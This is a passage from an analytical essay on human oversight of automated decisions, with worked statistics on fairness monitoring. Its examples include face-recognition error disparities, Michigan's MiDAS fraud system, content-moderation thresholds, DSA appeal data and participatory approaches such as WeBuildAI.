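A system that satisfies a criterion at launch may later stop doing so. Brookings' *Fairness in machine learning* warns that someone often has to audit a system again as it learns from new users. Even a model that never changes can stop satisfying a criterion if the people it rates change. Suppose the tool in the worked example keeps its error rates for group B, but the group's base rate falls from 20% to 10%. Among 1,000 people, it will make 80 correct and 45 wrong high-risk ratings, so its PPV falls from 80% to 64%.

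### A practical test

Before using the system, an organisation can test whether a criterion is simple by asking whether people can state it, whether they agree on it, and whether they can measure it.

Stating a fairness criterion requires naming the outcome, the groups, the rate to compare and the largest acceptable gap between groups. For example, "The software must wrongly reject genuine applicants of each race at rates within one percentage point of each other" is specific enough to replace a vague requirement to "treat applicants fairly". Agreement on the criterion need not be unanimous, and a specific law may settle it. Measuring the criterion requires trustworthy outcome data for enough people in every group, including people the system would turn away.

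| Decision | State it? | Agree on it? | Measure it in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check for a loan | Yes | Largely | Yes, with volunteers whose identity is known |
| Skin-examination app | Yes | Largely | Yes, if specialists examine every patient in a varied trial |
| Approval of the loan | Yes, in several ways | No | Partly, because refused applicants have no outcome |
| Risk score for defendants | Yes, in several ways | No | Partly, because arrests stand in for offences |
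| Video-interview score | Yes | Perhaps | Rarely, because employers don't see how rejected candidates would have worked |
| Filter for political posts | With difficulty | No | No |

The answers in the table are judgements, and a particular bank or employer might answer differently. A criterion is simple only if all three answers are yes. By this test, the same lender can have a simple criterion for checking identities and a complex one for approving loans. If people can neither agree on a criterion nor measure it, they have to agree on one first, because until then they don't know what to measure.

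### Is any criterion simple?

Some critics would say that no criterion passes. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that fairness metrics can at best alert people to a problem in the wider decision-making system, and that nobody should treat them as constraints to satisfy. Even if COMPAS had shown no racial disparity, it would still be debatable whether a state may detain people for crimes they have not yet committed. Hiring software can pass a bias audit without good evidence that it predicts how well people will do the job, and it could then be unfair to both women and men even if it treated them alike. In one test that Narayanan cites, a video-interview tool scored the same recording much higher after testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

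This is a good argument against believing that a decision is fair because it satisfies a simple criterion, but it is less convincing against the distinction between simple and complex criteria. Most people would accept that an identity check should not wrongly reject more Black applicants than white ones, and a lender can check whether it does, even though this leaves open whether the lender should require a face scan at all.

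The mathematical conflict also matters less when a system is very accurate, as a good identity check can be. If the tool in the worked example had a PPV of 99% and an FNR of 1%, its false positive rate would be 1% for group A and 0.25% for group B. Group A's rate would still be four times group B's, but the tool would wrongly rate only five people in group A and two in group B as high-risk, instead of 100 and 40.

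Narayanan mentions a few cases in which an organisation could treat the problem as a discriminatory algorithm and change or scrap it, including Amazon's recruitment program and a British police tool that flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. He thinks such cases are uncommon. If he is right, organisations should assume that a criterion is complex until they have shown otherwise.

### What case review and aggregate monitoring can find

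Suppose an officer reviews every high-risk rating in the worked example and recognises every mistake. She will find that one rating in five is wrong in each group, and even if she counts carefully, she may well conclude that the tool treats the groups alike. The disparity appears only when someone divides the number of wrong high-risk ratings in each group by the number of people in that group who would not reoffend. Most of those people had low-risk ratings, so she never saw their files.

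Finding a disparity in rates therefore requires aggregate monitoring that includes people the system did not flag. For most of the criteria, it also requires data on what happened to them later. Adding reviewers would not help if they all read the same flagged files.

Aggregate monitoring can also miss errors in individual records. When ProPublica matched COMPAS scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, it checked a random sample of 400 cases and found errors in 3.75%, or 15 people. If a court's own records contained similar errors, a defendant might get a high score because of someone else's crimes. A comparison between groups would not reveal such errors if they were equally common in every group, but a person who read the file with the defendant might notice the mistake in minutes. Calibration would not protect the defendant either, because a calibrated score of 70% describes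 the whole group of people who receive it, not any one person.

For this reason Narayanan is particularly concerned about explanations and appeals, which apply to individual decisions, whereas bias audits mostly concern a system's design. He observes that governments have often used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud based on flawed data, without giving them a chance to appeal. In the Netherlands, the scandal over one such system led the prime minister and his cabinet to resign.

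## When a machine decides, when is checking afterwards enough?

According to Boston College, a lender whose software verifies applicants' identities needs "only" reactive oversight. This is plausible if people find the software's errors while the lender can still correct them. That depends on how many cases they can check, how quickly they can check them, and how a wrongful rejection affects the applicant in the meantime.

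### From the log to the remedy

The lender starts by keeping a log. For each application it records the software's score and version, the threshold, the result, the date and, where the law allows, the applicant's group. Without the version, nobody can later tell which applicants a faulty update affected.

The log shows which applicants the software rejected but not which rejections were wrong, so staff have to check a sample, perhaps by inviting people to a branch with their documents. Suppose 2,000 people from one group apply in a month and the software rejects 150. Staff check 50 of the 150, chosen at random, and find that 20 are genuine, which suggests about 60 wrongful rejections among the 150. To get a rate, the lender divides by the number of genuine applicants, including those it accepted. If nearly all of the 1,850 accepted applicants are genuine, the rate is about 60 in 1,910, or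 3.1%. The estimate will be too low if many genuine applicants ignore the invitation because they have already gone to another lender.

The lender then compares the rate with those of other groups and raises an alarm if the gap exceeds a limit. It should set the limit before measuring the gap, because a manager who has already seen a gap of 1.8 points can usually justify a limit of two.

After an alarm, developers correct the system, for instance by changing the threshold or improving the instructions for taking the photograph. Other staff search the log, reopen the applications of people the software wrongly rejected, and compensate them for any losses the delay caused. The Boston College account mentions only the developers' work.

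### How long detection takes

Suppose the software wrongly rejects 2% of genuine applicants in a large group and 4% in a smaller one. Chance alone could produce such a gap in a small sample. The usual formula for the number of genuine applicants that the lender must verify in each group is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% if the rates are really equal (5% significance), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real (80% power). For 2% and 4%, n is about 1,140.

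If the lender verifies 100 genuine applicants a week from the smaller group, it will need over eleven weeks. In that time the software will wrongly reject about 46 of them, 23 more than it would at the lower rate. These figures count only verified applicants. If the lender verified one genuine applicant in ten, the software would wrongly reject about 230 more people in total than it would at the lower rate.

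| Error rate in the smaller group (2% in the larger) | Verified cases needed per group | Weeks at 100 a week | Additional wrongful rejections by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3,800 | 38 | 38 |
| 4% | 1,140 | 11 | 23 |
| 8% | 210 | 2 | 12 |

A small disparity can do more damage than a large one before anyone detects it, because detecting a one-point gap takes more than three times as many cases as detecting a two-point gap. Gaube and colleagues describe group fairness monitoring as using days or weeks of data, but a small group may require months of data.

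A manager will not want to wait eleven weeks before checking. But if he repeats the same test every week, each test can raise a false alarm, so the chance of at least one rises above 5%. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that update an estimate of bias after every decision. Some have an error bound that holds at all times at once, so a manager can check as often as he likes.

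Another method, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), keeps a running total of small excesses. Each week the lender subtracts an allowance from the observed gap and adds the result to the total, which never falls below zero. Suppose the lender again verifies 100 people per group each week, sets the allowance at one percentage point, and has the alarm sound when the total reaches eight points. A true gap of two points then adds one point a week on average, so the alarm sounds after about eight weeks. If there is no true gap, a false alarm should come only once in several years. Setting the alarm at five points would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms. *KAISEN* (2026), which applies CUSUM to models of clinical risk, reports both the delay and the rate of false alarms, but presents the work as a first attempt well short of a validated tool. It also warns that fairness can get worse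 while overall accuracy looks stable.

Such monitoring still seems to be uncommon. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) points out that two open-source fairness toolkits, AIF360 and Fairlearn, evaluate a model at a single point in time. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify does check live data, recalculating bias measures for each scheduled period and sending an alert when the confidence interval (the range of plausible values) falls outside an allowed range. Because it evaluates each period separately, it could miss a small gap that persists for months.

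An identity check is much easier to monitor than a prediction about the future, because the truth already exists on the day of the decision. With a prediction, the monitor has to wait for the outcome. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) replayed COMPAS scores from 2013 and 2014 in chronological order to see when a monitor would have detected unequal error rates, and reports that the first two years passed without a verdict on those rates. The paper gives this delay little weight because courts use such tools for a long time, but it might matter more to a defendant whom the tool misjudged in the first year.

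### How face-recognition errors differ between groups

In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested face-recognition algorithms for demographic differences, using 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. It has continued to test new algorithms since. Two kinds of error matter to a lender. In a false non-match, the software rejects a genuine person, and in a false match it accepts an impostor. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false non-matches depend heavily on the photograph. Poor lighting can raise the rate for people with dark skin, and a camera that isn't adjusted for height can raise it for very tall or short people. False matches differ between groups even when the photographs are good, for example because the developers trained the algorithm on too few people from a group.

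The differences in false matches can be enormous. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a set of NIST slides from June 2026, gives results for a 2023 algorithm with a single threshold for everyone, which should produce about three false matches in 100,000 comparisons. When the algorithm compared different people of the same sex, age group and country of birth, it falsely matched about

- 1 pair in 72 among Nigerian women over 65,
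- 1 in 200 among Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and
- 1 in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35.

The rate for the older Nigerian women was about 220 times the rate for the young Polish men. These are extremes from one algorithm, and Grother shows that others behave differently. Some Chinese algorithms, for example, have low false-match rates on Chinese faces. He advises users to collect data on false matches and watch for variation during operation.

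A lender that monitors only its rejections would miss this problem. The victim of a false match is the owner of the stolen passport, who never applied for the loan and may first hear of it from a debt collector.

In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) measured wrongful rejections under more realistic conditions. Working with the US General Services Administration, they tested five commercial products by having 3,991 people photograph themselves and an identity card with their own mobile devices. The products wrongly rejected between 10.5% and 53.1% of participants, far more than in the worked example. One product rejected 15.8% overall, but over 21% of Black participants and of those with the darkest skin, rates outside the researchers' margin for chance. For two products, every group's rate was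 within the margin.

Participants did not learn whether a photograph had failed, so real applicants who can try again may do better. But the results exclude people who gave up partway, some for technical reasons. The margins were also wide. For the product with the fewest errors, any group with an error rate between 6% and 15% counted as fairly treated, so a gap of several points could have gone undetected.

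### Who appeals

To appeal, a person has to know that there was a decision, suspect a mistake, find out where to complain, and have the time and evidence to do it. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) notes that people may not know that an automated system has made a decision about them. An applicant whose photograph fails, for instance, may think the problem is her phone.

Appeals can also hide a disparity. In the worked example, the software wrongly rejected about 46 people in the smaller group and 23 in the larger. If one in five of the 46 and two in five of the 23 appeal, and all of them win, each group will have about nine successful appeals. This makes the software look even-handed, although about 37 people in the smaller group remain wrongly rejected.

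Still, unlike monitoring, appeals reverse individual decisions and can start on the first day, and the person appealing may know facts that no log contains. They work less well for a social media filter, where people often dispute the rule itself. The law also gives a right to human review of only some decisions. If many appeals succeed, the lender has good reason to check the cases of people who did not appeal, but it learns very little about its error rate if few people appeal.

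### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to process claims and look for benefit fraud. MiDAS was not machine learning. The agency used logic trees, which are rules that people write in advance, according to an appeals court opinion on FindLaw. The case therefore reveals little about biases that a model learns from data, but it shows what can happen when a machine makes the final decision and people check it late.

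An earlier opinion, in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), on Justia, sets out the process. The software

1. flagged a possible problem in someone's records,
2. generated a questionnaire,
3. used the logic trees to decide whether she had committed fraud,
4. generated a notice of the decision, and
5. began to collect the money, for example by intercepting tax refunds and garnishing wages.

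A person could carry out some of these stages, but no stage required one. If the claimant did not return the questionnaire, the rules led to a finding of fraud. She then had 30 days to appeal.

Between late 2013 and mid-2015 the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state reviewed some of them and found that 93% were wrong. The Associated Press (2017) reported that this figure covers decisions the computer made, and it may not hold for the cases the state had not yet reviewed. Estimates of how many people the system wrongly accused range from at least 20,000 (Open Minds, *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017) to about 40,000 (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). Open Minds also reports that only 8% of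 appeals upheld the finding of fraud. People who appeal are not a random sample, but their results were very close to the state review's.

A small random sample is enough to detect an error rate this high. MiDAS flagged about 2,400 cases a month. If the early cases were like those the state later reviewed, an investigator who checked 30 at random in the first month would have found about 28 mistakes.

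Instead, the automated decisions continued for nearly two years. Testimony in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* suggests why. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who directed the agency's policy group, said he had recommended against using the logic trees to find fraud, but his advice "went unheeded". He and the head of the project also investigated a complaint that the agency tended to treat every overpayment as fraud, and the project head testified that they did not find that it did. The agency's director got updates every week or two and could order changes, but said she was unaware of any problems. The head of collections had no power to stop collecting, and her staff told callers with questions about appeals to hang up and call another number.

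In about August 2015, staff warned the director that the system was finding fraud too often, and she had the automatic decisions switched off. In November the US Department of Labor formally found that those decisions had violated federal regulations.

Growth in the fund for penalties and interest from people accused of fraud was another warning sign. Michigan Public reports that the fund grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. Noticing this didn't require verifying any cases, though an agency that expected to catch more fraud could have taken it for success.

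Appeals did not make up for the lack of monitoring. The district court concluded that the forms did not adequately inform people that the agency was accusing them of fraud. According to Open Minds, the state auditor found that poor notice kept people from appealing in time. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) describes innocent people who faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

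Remedies came slowly. The state had repaid $5.4 million by December 2016. After a lawsuit, the agency agreed to send fraud decisions by post as well as email and to keep delaying collection during appeals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017). The state's Supreme Court did not establish until July 2022 that people could generally sue Michigan for money when its officers violated their constitutional rights, as the ACLU of Michigan's *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency* explains. About 3,000 people waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement, or roughly $6,700 each, which a court approved in January 2024. Carr writes that many had lost their homes or gone bankrupt in the meantime, and that some still fail credit checks.

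### When later checking is enough

Suppose a system makes N wrong decisions a week, and people need T weeks to find the fault and correct it. Each wrong decision does an amount of harm h. A remedy eventually reaches a share c of the people affected and undoes a share u of the harm to each of them. The harm that remains is

N × T × h × (1 − cu).

The remaining harm stays small under four conditions. Errors must be observable, since otherwise T has no limit. Detection must be fast compared with the flow of decisions, so that N × T stays low. The harm must be reversible (u close to 1), and remedies must reach the people harmed (c close to 1). Because c and u multiply, a lender that finds half of the people it wronged and repays 80% of their losses still leaves 60% of the harm in place. That may be acceptable if h is tiny, as with a library card.

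The typology's test of whether fairness is simple mainly concerns the first condition, but MiDAS shows that the others matter too. Detecting the errors took nearly two years, no payment could fully undo a foreclosure or bankruptcy, and compensation reached many people late. Yet the decision to accuse someone of fraud seems to belong in the typology's cell for reactive oversight, because nearly everyone agrees that a state should accuse only people who have committed fraud, and an investigator can usually find out whether someone has.

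In the typology's defence, Michigan did not practise reactive oversight, because nobody routinely verified the decisions. A monthly sample would probably have exposed the fault within weeks, but by then the system would already have flagged some 2,400 people, and someone out of work can miss a rent or mortgage payment before a correction arrives. The Department of Labor insisted on a full investigation and a chance to reply before each finding of fraud, which seems right where h is high and u is low.

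The lender's identity check comes closer to meeting the conditions, especially if the applicant can immediately retake the photograph or bring her passport to a branch. Most people the software wrongly rejects could then get their loan within a day or two, so the eleven weeks the lender needs to detect a disparity would matter much less. But if someone loses a house because of the delay, or the same software controls access to money she needs for food, she may suffer harm that no later correction can undo.

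Even the lender need not rely only on checking afterwards. A trial before release, of the kind that Morse and colleagues recommend, could reveal a large disparity before the software turns any customer away. Fatima and colleagues found one product's higher error rate for Black users by testing volunteers who had no loan at stake. A lender that skips such a trial saves money, but the harm falls on genuine applicants whom the software rejects. Even after a trial, the lender still has to check afterwards, because phones, applicants and software all change.

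## When a machine decides and fairness is disputed, what must people settle first?

A lender can usually find out whether an applicant its software rejected was genuine. A social media platform that removes posts for harassment has no such fact to check, so people have to decide what counts as a mistake before they can look for mistakes. That is why the 2021 typology assigns proactive oversight to content filters.

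### From a rule to a label

Before a machine can learn a rule such as "no harassment", the platform has to write out the rule and its exceptions. A filter learns from posts that people have labelled, so in practice harassment means whatever the labellers marked as harassment. The platform must decide, for example, whether the rule protects politicians as fully as private people, and whether someone may repeat an insult to complain about it. The labelling instructions then show how the rule applies to examples and specify how much context labellers see, since a joke between friends can look like a threat on its own.

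The choice of labellers matters as much. Suppose five people label a post and the majority decides. If three find it harmless, the filter learns to treat it as harmless, even if the two who object are the only labellers from the group the post insults.

Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains how the company estimates its wrongful removals on Facebook and Instagram. People label a sample of removed posts. Sometimes two people label the same post, and a third decides if they disagree. This guards well against carelessness, but if the first two disagree about what the rule means, the third vote hides their disagreement without resolving it.

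Changes in labelling can also make it harder to tell whether a filter is improving. Meta publishes "prevalence", an estimate of how much of the content people see breaks its rules. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the prevalence of nudity and of violent content rose on both Facebook and Instagram, largely because the company had changed how it trained reviewers and organised their work. A platform can separate changes in labelling from changes in content by having people relabel an old sample under the new instructions.

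### How many wrongful removals to accept

Suppose the filter estimates the probability p that a post breaks the rule. Let W be the harm of removing a harmless post and M the harm of leaving a violating one up. Removal does less harm on average when (1 − p)W < pM, which means when

p > W / (W + M).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the filter should remove anything with more than a 50% chance of being a violation. If a wrongful removal is nine times as bad as a missed violation, the threshold rises to 90%. If missing a violation is nine times as bad, as it might be for a death threat, the threshold falls to 10%. The formula is easy, but people disagree about how bad each mistake is, which is what W and M measure. Whoever sets the threshold chooses a ratio between them, even if nobody discusses it.

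Here is what the choice might do to 10,000 posts, of which 100 break the rule:

| Threshold | Rightly removed | Wrongly removed | Violating posts left up | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 | 30 | 20 | 73% | 80% |
| 90% | 47 | 3 | 53 | 94% | 47% |

Precision is the share of removals that were correct, and recall is the share of violating posts that the filter removed. The higher threshold prevents nine in ten wrongful removals but leaves up more than twice as many violating posts.

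Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures that large platforms must publish under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). For its automated moderation in the second half of 2025, Facebook reported 96% precision, 52% recall and 100% accuracy. Accuracy can be high when few posts break the rules, even if the filter misses many of them. If 20 posts in 10,000 break the rules, a filter with that precision and recall misses about ten of them and wrongly removes fewer than one other post, so it is right 99.9% of the time. Platforms should also report these figures for each of the EU's 24 official languages, but only Facebook and Instagram covered them all. Without figures for each language, a filter that works well in English and badly in Maltese could look excellent overall.

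### Which feedback may retrain the filter

A filter needs new examples as slang changes, and user reports are a cheap source of them. But they also let users influence what the filter removes. Suppose 1,000 ordinary users respond to posts that mention a protest movement, and 900 mark the posts as fine while 100 report them as harassment. Then 150 opponents of the movement agree to report 20 of the posts each. Reports now make up 3,100 of the 4,000 responses, or 78%. If the platform retrains its filter on these responses, the filter may learn to treat the movement's name as a sign of harassment. It would then remove such posts before anyone could mark them as fine, so the next round of data would contain even less evidence that they were harmless.

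To vet such feedback, as Boston College recommends, staff could start by counting each account once. In the example, this would leave 250 reports among 1,150 responses, or 22%. A stricter platform would use reports only to choose which posts its trained labellers examine. Before releasing a retrained filter, staff can run it on a fixed set of posts with agreed labels and check every kind of post it now treats differently. A limit meant for manipulators would also discount honest users' reports if a group under attack reported hundreds of posts on the same day.

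Platforms do not seem to look very hard for abusive reports. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* totals very large platforms' disclosures for the second half of 2025. They suspended users 1,654,304 times for filing plainly unfounded complaints about moderation, nearly always on YouTube, and 438 times for filing plainly unfounded notices against other people's content. Unfounded notices may be rarer than unfounded complaints, but probably not by a factor of nearly 4,000.

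### When to stop it

People should also agree beforehand on what would make them switch the filter off, who may do it, and what happens to posts while it is off. For example, a duty manager might have to stop the filter if more than 15% of a daily sample of removals were wrong. Ordinary posts could then stay up until someone reported them, while suspected images of child abuse stayed hidden until a person had reviewed them. Errors can rise suddenly. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug in late 2025 more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period".

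### Meta's change of January 2025

Platforms use "proactive" in a different sense, to describe removing a post before anyone reports it. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives a "proactive rate", the share of violating posts Meta acted on that it found before users reported them. A platform could have a very high proactive rate with no proactive oversight if it trained a filter on last year's removals and released it without examining it. Another could spend months agreeing on rules and labels and still have a low rate because its filter acts only on reported posts.

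In January 2025 Meta reduced its proactive enforcement. Its filters, which had looked for any violation, would now concentrate on illegal and severe ones and need more confidence before removing anything. For other violations, Meta would wait for a report. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called this "a trade-off" in the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*. He said Meta would catch "less bad stuff" but take down fewer innocent people's posts. In the terms used above, he raised W relative to M. He at least did so openly, although waiting for reports also gives organised groups more influence over which posts Meta examines.

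Meta changed some of its rules at the same time, and the two changes need to be judged separately. EFF, an American digital rights group, thought less automated flagging and more staff for appeals were good ideas in theory, but condemned rule changes that would enable hate. Better precision could not resolve that complaint, because Meta measures precision against its own rules.

*Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (Meta, 2025) estimates that one or two in ten of Meta's removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, leaving aside large spam attacks. Meta then audited its automated systems, switched off those that made too many mistakes, and raised the thresholds for removal. It says it halved mistakes in the United States within a quarter. But it also removed much less content. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that spam removals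 fell from 730 million to 366 million, and that Meta did not explain how it calculated the halving. A company that removes half as many posts will make about half as many wrongful removals even if its filters are no more accurate.

Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is a fairer test. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts worldwide precision at over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, and at about 91% and 92% respectively by mid-2026. If the earlier estimate of one or two mistakes in ten covers similar removals, this suggests a modest improvement.

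The downside is harder to establish. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 to about 0.09% a quarter later. Meta attributed that rise partly to its effort to reduce mistakes. By the second quarter of 2026, prevalence was 0.20–0.21%. Meta attributes the latest rise to world events, but the change in reviewers' training makes the whole series hard to interpret.

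An average over everything people see can also hide harm to a few targets. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports on a study of nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives. In the six months after Meta reduced moderation, abusive comments tripled and threats of violence quadrupled. The language models that classified the comments were right only about 79% of the time, so the size of the increase is uncertain, though errors at a constant rate would not produce a tripling by themselves. A bigger problem is that American politics also changed in those months, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the two causes. Threats of violence are also presumably among the severe violations that Meta's filters were still meant to catch.

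### What a reversal rate can show

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms send a statement of reasons to a public database each time they restrict content. In early September 2026, the database, which the European Commission runs, listed 3.8 billion statements from the previous 180 days, and 43% of the decisions were fully automated. Many of the statements concern products in online shops rather than speech.

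The 43% figure is only as reliable as the platforms' own labels. Of the social media platforms Trujillo and colleagues studied, TikTok described 91% of its decisions as fully automated. X described almost none of its decisions that way, although it supposedly processed nearly all of them on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. Facebook and Instagram marked no decisions as fully automated, while their separate transparency reports described extensive automation.

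Users often win when they appeal. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions in the first two years and that platforms reversed 30% of them. For the second half of 2025, Maynard finds that platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million (39.1%) of the 45.3 million complaints whose outcomes they disclosed. The rate was 46.2% at TikTok and 9.6% at YouTube.

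Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the DSA offers to a "self-graded error rate". It shows that platforms often disagree with their own first decisions, and a sudden rise would be a good reason to investigate. But it covers only the removals that people appealed, so it doesn't measure the share of all removals that were wrong. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 20,000 people appeal, and 8,000 win. Its reversal rate is 40%. If nobody else had a good case, only 0.8% of its removals were wrong, but if a tenth of the people who didn't appeal had one, the figure is over 10%. YouTube's low rate could mean that it removes posts carefully, reviews appeals grudgingly, or receives many hopeless appeals.

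Independent review is more informative, provided the reviewer can see the post. In the same half-year, out-of-court bodies decided 85.5% of disputes against the platforms, but much of that figure may reflect missing evidence. *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*, a German article on the dispute body Appeals Centre Europe, reports that platforms failed to supply the content in more than 7,000 of the Centre's roughly 10,000 decisions, in which case the user wins automatically. In the nearly 3,000 cases it could examine, the Centre disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. It thought 52% of the disputed removals were wrong and 63% of the disputed posts that platforms had left up should have been removed. Appeals by people whose posts were removed cannot reveal this second kind of mistake.

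These reviews mostly test whether a platform followed its own rules, since 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms. They do not settle who should have a say in those rules.

### Letting affected people set the criterion

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tested one answer to this question with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food to organisations that feed people. Sending each donation to the nearest organisation saves volunteers' time, but needier places may be further away. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff disagreed about how to weigh distance against need.

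Each participant built a model of her own view. She repeatedly chose between two possible recipients that differed in factors such as distance, local poverty and the time since their last donation, and software inferred how much each factor mattered to her. She could also write a scoring rule by hand and keep whichever version represented her better. When a donation came in, every participant's model ranked the recipients, and the system combined the rankings by Borda count, which awards points by rank. With three recipients, first place earns two points, second place one and third place none. If three models rank them A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, then A gets six points, B seven and C two, so B wins although most models put A first. The method tends to favour an option that nearly everyone can accept over one that a bare majority prefers.

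Participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs. In a test on past donations, the combined algorithm sent food to poorer areas than the charity's staff had, without making the journeys much longer. Building the models also showed that staff had been deciding inconsistently. These results are encouraging, but they come from one charity whose members broadly shared its purpose. People who disagree about political speech may not want a compromise, and a platform could hardly ask all its users to compare dozens of pairs of posts.

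Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, asked less of the people involved. Using comments that thousands of people had rated for toxicity, they trained a model to predict how each rater would label a new comment, rather than training it on the majority's label. A moderator then specifies a jury, for instance twelve people of whom six are women and four are Black. The system draws matching raters from the data, predicts each one's rating, and combines the ratings into a verdict. It can also show the moderator who would have dissented and how a different jury would have decided.

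When moderators used jury learning to compose their own juries, they chose diverse ones, and the verdicts differed from those of an ordinary classifier on 14% of comments. The choice of labellers therefore affects a substantial share of decisions, though this does not show that the new verdicts were fairer. Jury learning makes the choice of whose views count explicit, but someone still has to make that choice. Here it is the moderator, so the people affected have little control. The "jurors" are predictions about people who once labelled other comments, and those people cannot discuss the case or refuse to take part.

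### New cases and bad systems

One objection to settling things beforehand is that nobody can foresee every case. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that automation requires an institution to fix its criteria in advance, which leaves no room for unanticipated details. In its example, a system for allocating carers asked whether a person had any foot problems, and an assessor entered that one man had none because he was an amputee. A filter will also receive posts its criteria did not anticipate, such as new slurs or footage of violence posted as evidence of a crime.

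People can also agree on how to handle surprises, by letting moderators make exceptions and setting dates for revising the rule, but exceptions can undo the agreement. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, model an organisation in which strategists choose an algorithm to serve certain values while caseworkers make the final decisions. If nothing limits the caseworkers, the strategists have no control over which values the system realises. Even if caseworkers may change only a small share of decisions, strategists who ignore those changes can choose the wrong algorithm. A platform that lets moderators depart from an agreed rule should therefore record the exceptions and report them to the people who agreed on it, so that they can decide whether the rule or the moderators need to change.

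The chapter's other, more fundamental objection is that debating how to distribute benefits and burdens within an unjust institution is at best a waste of time and may help sustain the institution. For example, making facial analysis equally accurate for all races does not address people's fear that governments will use it for oppression. Likewise, a platform might consult users at length about its harassment threshold and never ask whether it should promote the posts that provoke harassment.

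This is a good reason to ask first whether anyone should use the system at all, and to let participants answer no. WeBuildAI and jury learning don't include that question. The same argument is a weaker reason to refuse consultation about filters, because a large platform will remove some posts whatever its critics do, and by refusing, the people most affected would lose what influence they have. Whether that influence is real depends on what the platform changes as a result. Meta reports that it has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of 326 recommendations from its Oversight Board, the outside body that reviews its moderation. The figure would be more useful if Meta separated the recommendations it carried out from those it only explored.

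## When a person decides, how does a machine's advice change the decision?

Under informed reliance, a family doctor who uses a skin-examination app learns how the app may be unfair and then decides alone. Boston College considers that lesson sufficient. It is sufficient only if she changes the right decisions by the right amount, and keeps doing so when she is busy and the app has been correct all week.

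### What the lesson has to contain

Suppose 5% of patients with a suspicious bump have a serious disease, and the app correctly clears 90% of healthy patients whatever their skin colour. It detects 90% of disease on light skin but only 70% on dark skin. The chance that a patient has the disease even though the app has cleared her is then

light skin: (0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.6%

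dark skin: (0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 1.7%.

If the doctor refers anyone whose risk exceeds 1%, she should refer every patient with dark skin, including those the app clears, so the app doesn't help her with these patients. If she refers only people whose risk exceeds 2%, she should follow the app for everyone. Her response to the bias should therefore depend on her threshold, and to choose it she needs figures like these as well as the direction of the error.

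### Following, rejecting and choosing

Even a doctor who knows the figures may use the advice badly. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias causes. The doctor makes an omission error if she overlooks a disease because the app did not flag it, and a commission error if she orders a needless biopsy because the app flagged something, despite contrary evidence in the patient's history. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper link automation bias to complex tasks and time pressure, and suggest that people are less prone to it when they have to answer for their decisions.

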